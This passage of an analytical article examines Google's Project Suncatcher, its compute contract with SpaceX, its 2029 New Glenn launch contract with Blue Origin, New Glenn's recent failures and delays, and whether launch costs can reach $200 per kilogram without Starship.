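Google could also terminate the contract if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September, after a one-month grace period, and either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Neither clause concerns rockets, and the reported terms do not commit Google to buying a launch.

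The price is some evidence of how much Google values getting computing quickly. The monthly fee works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a GPU-hour costs $2.37 to provide on the ground and $8.64 in orbit with 2026 technology. The comparison is loose because Google is also paying for other hardware and SpaceX's profit, and the chips may be different. Still, a company willing to pay this much might also pay a premium for computing in orbit if it arrived soon enough. Suncatcher can't meet that need, because its first heavy-lift launch isn't due until around the time the contract ends.

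### The contract with Blue Origin

Blue Origin announced on 19 November 2026 that Google had chosen New Glenn for a Suncatcher mission. The rocket would launch several satellites in the first quarter of 2029, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). Each satellite would have about as much computing capacity as a rack of servers in an ordinary data center. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) adds that the satellites would go to a sun-synchronous orbit and that Blue Origin did not disclose their number or the contract's value.

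A rack-sized satellite would be much larger than the October prototype with its four TPUs. The power needs of racks vary widely, but one that draws 100 kilowatts would need about 370 square meters of the solar panels in Google's study, three and a half times the area on a Starlink v2 mini. At 40 kg per kilowatt, each satellite would weigh 4 tonnes and five would weigh 20, slightly more than a Falcon 9 can carry when SpaceX recovers its booster. If the racks drew only 30 kilowatts, five satellites would weigh about 6 tonnes, and a Falcon 9 could lift them if they folded small enough.

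#### What New Glenn can do

New Glenn's current version, the 7x2, has seven engines on its first stage and two on its second. It can carry 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit, according to Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin*, about two and a half times as much as a reusable Falcon 9. It is also 7 meters wide, so it has more room for folded panels than Falcon 9's 5-meter fairing. Blue Origin lands the first stage on a ship and can fly it again, but must build a new upper stage for every launch.

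Wikipedia's *New Glenn* lists a cost of $68 million to $110 million per launch. If that is what customers pay, a full 45-tonne load costs about $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram, compared with $4,230 for a full Falcon 9 at its current list price. Google would pay more per kilogram because the rocket carries less to a sun-synchronous orbit and the test satellites may not fill it. With a 20-tonne load, the price would be $3,400 to $5,500 per kilogram, so the 2029 mission would not bring Google closer to paying $200 per kilogram.

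Google may have received a discount. Blue Origin charged NASA only about $20 million to launch two small spacecraft to Mars on New Glenn's second flight, according to the launch industry newsletter *Rocket Report*. NASA accepted a rocket with one earlier flight and no government certification, and tolerated several delays. A new supplier has good reason to offer such terms to attract customers, but they are a poor guide to what it will charge once the rocket is established. Even at $20 million, a full load would cost about $440 per kilogram.

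#### A difficult year for the rocket

New Glenn had flown only three times when Google signed up. On its second flight, in November 2025, it sent NASA spacecraft toward Mars and landed its booster. Only SpaceX had previously landed an orbital rocket's booster, according to *How Important Is Blue Origin’s Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

On New Glenn's third flight, on 19 April 2026, Blue Origin reused a booster for the first time, 157 days after the previous launch, and landed it on a barge about ten minutes after liftoff (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Origin Launches New Glenn, Suffers Issue Deploying Craft*, 2026). But one of the upper stage's engines produced too little thrust, and the rocket left AST SpaceMobile's communications satellite in an orbit too low for the satellite's own thrusters to correct. The Space Review reports that AST SpaceMobile decided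 to bring the satellite down.

A Blue Origin New Glenn rocket then exploded on its launch pad during an engine test on 28 May, days before it was due to launch 48 Amazon satellites. According to Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), the company's investigators traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve of a first-stage engine and said they could fix the problem with a small modification to existing engines. The fuel tanks at the pad survived, as did a booster and three upper stages in a nearby building.

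Repairs to the pad have taken longer than Blue Origin hoped. Its chief executive, Dave Limp, promised in June that New Glenn would fly again before the end of the year, but by early November the target was January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). Washenko (2026) also reported slow repairs in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*.

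Google therefore chose a rocket that was grounded and had lost the satellite on its latest flight. The 2029 date reduces the risk, since Blue Origin has more than two years to repair the pad and show that the rocket is reliable. But Blue Origin has a crowded schedule. Jack C. expects New Glenn to fly less than once a month in 2027. Blue Origin has to launch a lunar lander for a NASA test that year, and up to five more rockets for a robotic Moon landing that NASA hopes to see by the start of 2028.

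#### Why not SpaceX?

In *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026), Google presents the flight as part of a long-term effort to scale up AI computing in space. The Express Tribune and EconoTimes do not report why Google preferred New Glenn to a SpaceX rocket. Beals called the dedicated launch a milestone, and Jordan Charles, who runs the New Glenn program, said the companies would explore what computing in space could do for the wider space economy.

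The most plausible reason for the Blue Origin contract is that Google wants a second supplier. It had already used SpaceX for the October prototype, and the contract gives it some protection if SpaceX raises prices or runs short of rockets. A low introductory price could also have helped. New Glenn also launches from Florida, where rockets can fly south toward a sun-synchronous orbit, while Starship has so far flown only from Texas.

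Spreading launches among several companies is useful even when none of them is a competitor. Amazon has contracts with four launch providers. Besides the New Glenn explosion, it lost 40 satellites on 15 November when a United Launch Alliance Vulcan rocket failed to reach orbit. It could keep launching on Europe's Ariane 6, which flew again nine days later.

Blue Origin has its own plan for data center satellites, Project Sunrise, so Google would be helping to fund a potential competitor there as well. Blue Origin's founder, Jeff Bezos, also founded Amazon, which competes with Google in cloud computing. Using both SpaceX and Blue Origin makes Google less dependent on either one, but both launch companies have an interest in the same market as Google.

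Amazon's demand for launches could become a problem for Google before Project Sunrise does. On 3 December, two weeks after the Google announcement, Amazon ordered 120 New Glenn launches, on top of the 24 it had already ordered. Wall's *Rocket megadeal* (2026) says the new launches will help build and maintain the Leo constellation. They begin in 2029, according to SatNews' *Amazon Buys 120 New Glenn Launches From Blue Origin Starting in 2029* (2026). Google's single flight is due the same year. Amazon is also investing in Blue Origin's ships and launch facilities, so it will be a much more important customer than Google.

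Google may still use SpaceX despite its contract with Blue Origin. The Express Tribune and EconoTimes do not report whether the launch talks are continuing, or that Google promised to use only Blue Origin. Google calls the New Glenn mission its *first* heavy-lift launch, which suggests that it expects to buy more. It also plans to launch two more test satellites in 2027, before that mission.

### Can Google manage without Starship?

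Google doesn't need Starship for a test mission. New Glenn can lift several rack-sized satellites at once, and the price per kilogram matters little when the aim is to test whether the hardware works. At the listed price, the 2029 launch would cost Google about as much as two to four days of computing under its June contract with SpaceX.

Google could probably also build a first cluster without Starship. The study's example cluster has 81 satellites. If each weighed 575 kg, like a Starlink v2 mini, they would total 47 tonnes, slightly more than one New Glenn can carry. At 4 tonnes each, they would total 324 tonnes and need at least eight New Glenn launches, priced at $540 million to $880 million in all. Google could afford that, though it would be expensive for an experiment.

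A gigawatt of computing would be much harder to launch. The satellites would weigh 20,500 tonnes at the Starlink v2 mini's 20.5 kg per kilowatt, or 41,000 tonnes at the 41 kg per kilowatt of the middle design in *The $200/kg Threshold*. The table shows how many launches that would take and what a full launch would have to cost for Google to pay $200 per kilogram. Blue Origin is developing the New Glenn 9x4, a larger version of its current rocket with nearly twice the capacity.

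| Rocket | Payload to low Earth orbit (t) | Launches per gigawatt at 20.5 kg/kW | Launches per gigawatt at 41 kg/kW | Launch price that gives $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, booster recovered | 17.5 | 1,170 | 2,340 | $3.5 million |
| New Glenn 7x2 | 45 | 460 | 910 | $9 million |
| New Glenn 9x4 | up to about 90 | 230 | 460 | $18 million |
| Starship, currently advertised | 100 | 205 | 410 | $20 million |
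| Starship 4, planned | 200 | 103 | 205 | $40 million |

Google would have to repeat these launches about every five years to replace old satellites. Blue Origin says it is working toward building enough hardware for more than 100 flights a year. At a hundred launches a year, the 7x2 would take about five to nine years to put up one gigawatt, so the first satellites would be wearing out before the last ones arrived. The 9x4 would take about half as long, if Google could buy every flight.

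The 9x4 would carry nearly as much as SpaceX currently advertises for Starship, and its fairing would be 8.7 meters wide, close to Starship's 9. Size alone therefore doesn't make Starship essential. Starship's main advantage would be the recovery of its upper stage as well as its booster. For each launch, Blue Origin would have to build a new upper stage, prepare the rocket and make a profit for $9 million on a 7x2 or $18 million on a 9x4. Blue Origin's $20 million price for NASA was above both figures, and that was probably a special offer.

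Launch experience alone is unlikely to close the gap. Amazon's 120 new launches could carry up to about 8,500 tonnes, more than SpaceX had launched in total by March 2026. If New Glenn's three flights so far count as full loads, or 135 tonnes, Amazon's order would double the total mass Blue Origin has launched six times. Terzi and Nicoli find that costs within a single rocket family fall by about 6% to 8% with each doubling. At 7%, six doublings would reduce New Glenn's cost from $1,500 to $2,400 per kilogram to about $1,000 to $1,600. Even at the study's rate of 20% per doubling, the cost would still be roughly $400 to $640.

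These calculations treat New Glenn's 7x2 and 9x4 versions as one rocket, and a better design could suddenly lower the price, as Falcon 9 did for SpaceX. Blue Origin might also learn to recover its upper stage. Until it does, Google can use New Glenn to test Suncatcher and as an alternative in negotiations with SpaceX, but New Glenn's own costs will limit how far this lowers SpaceX's price.
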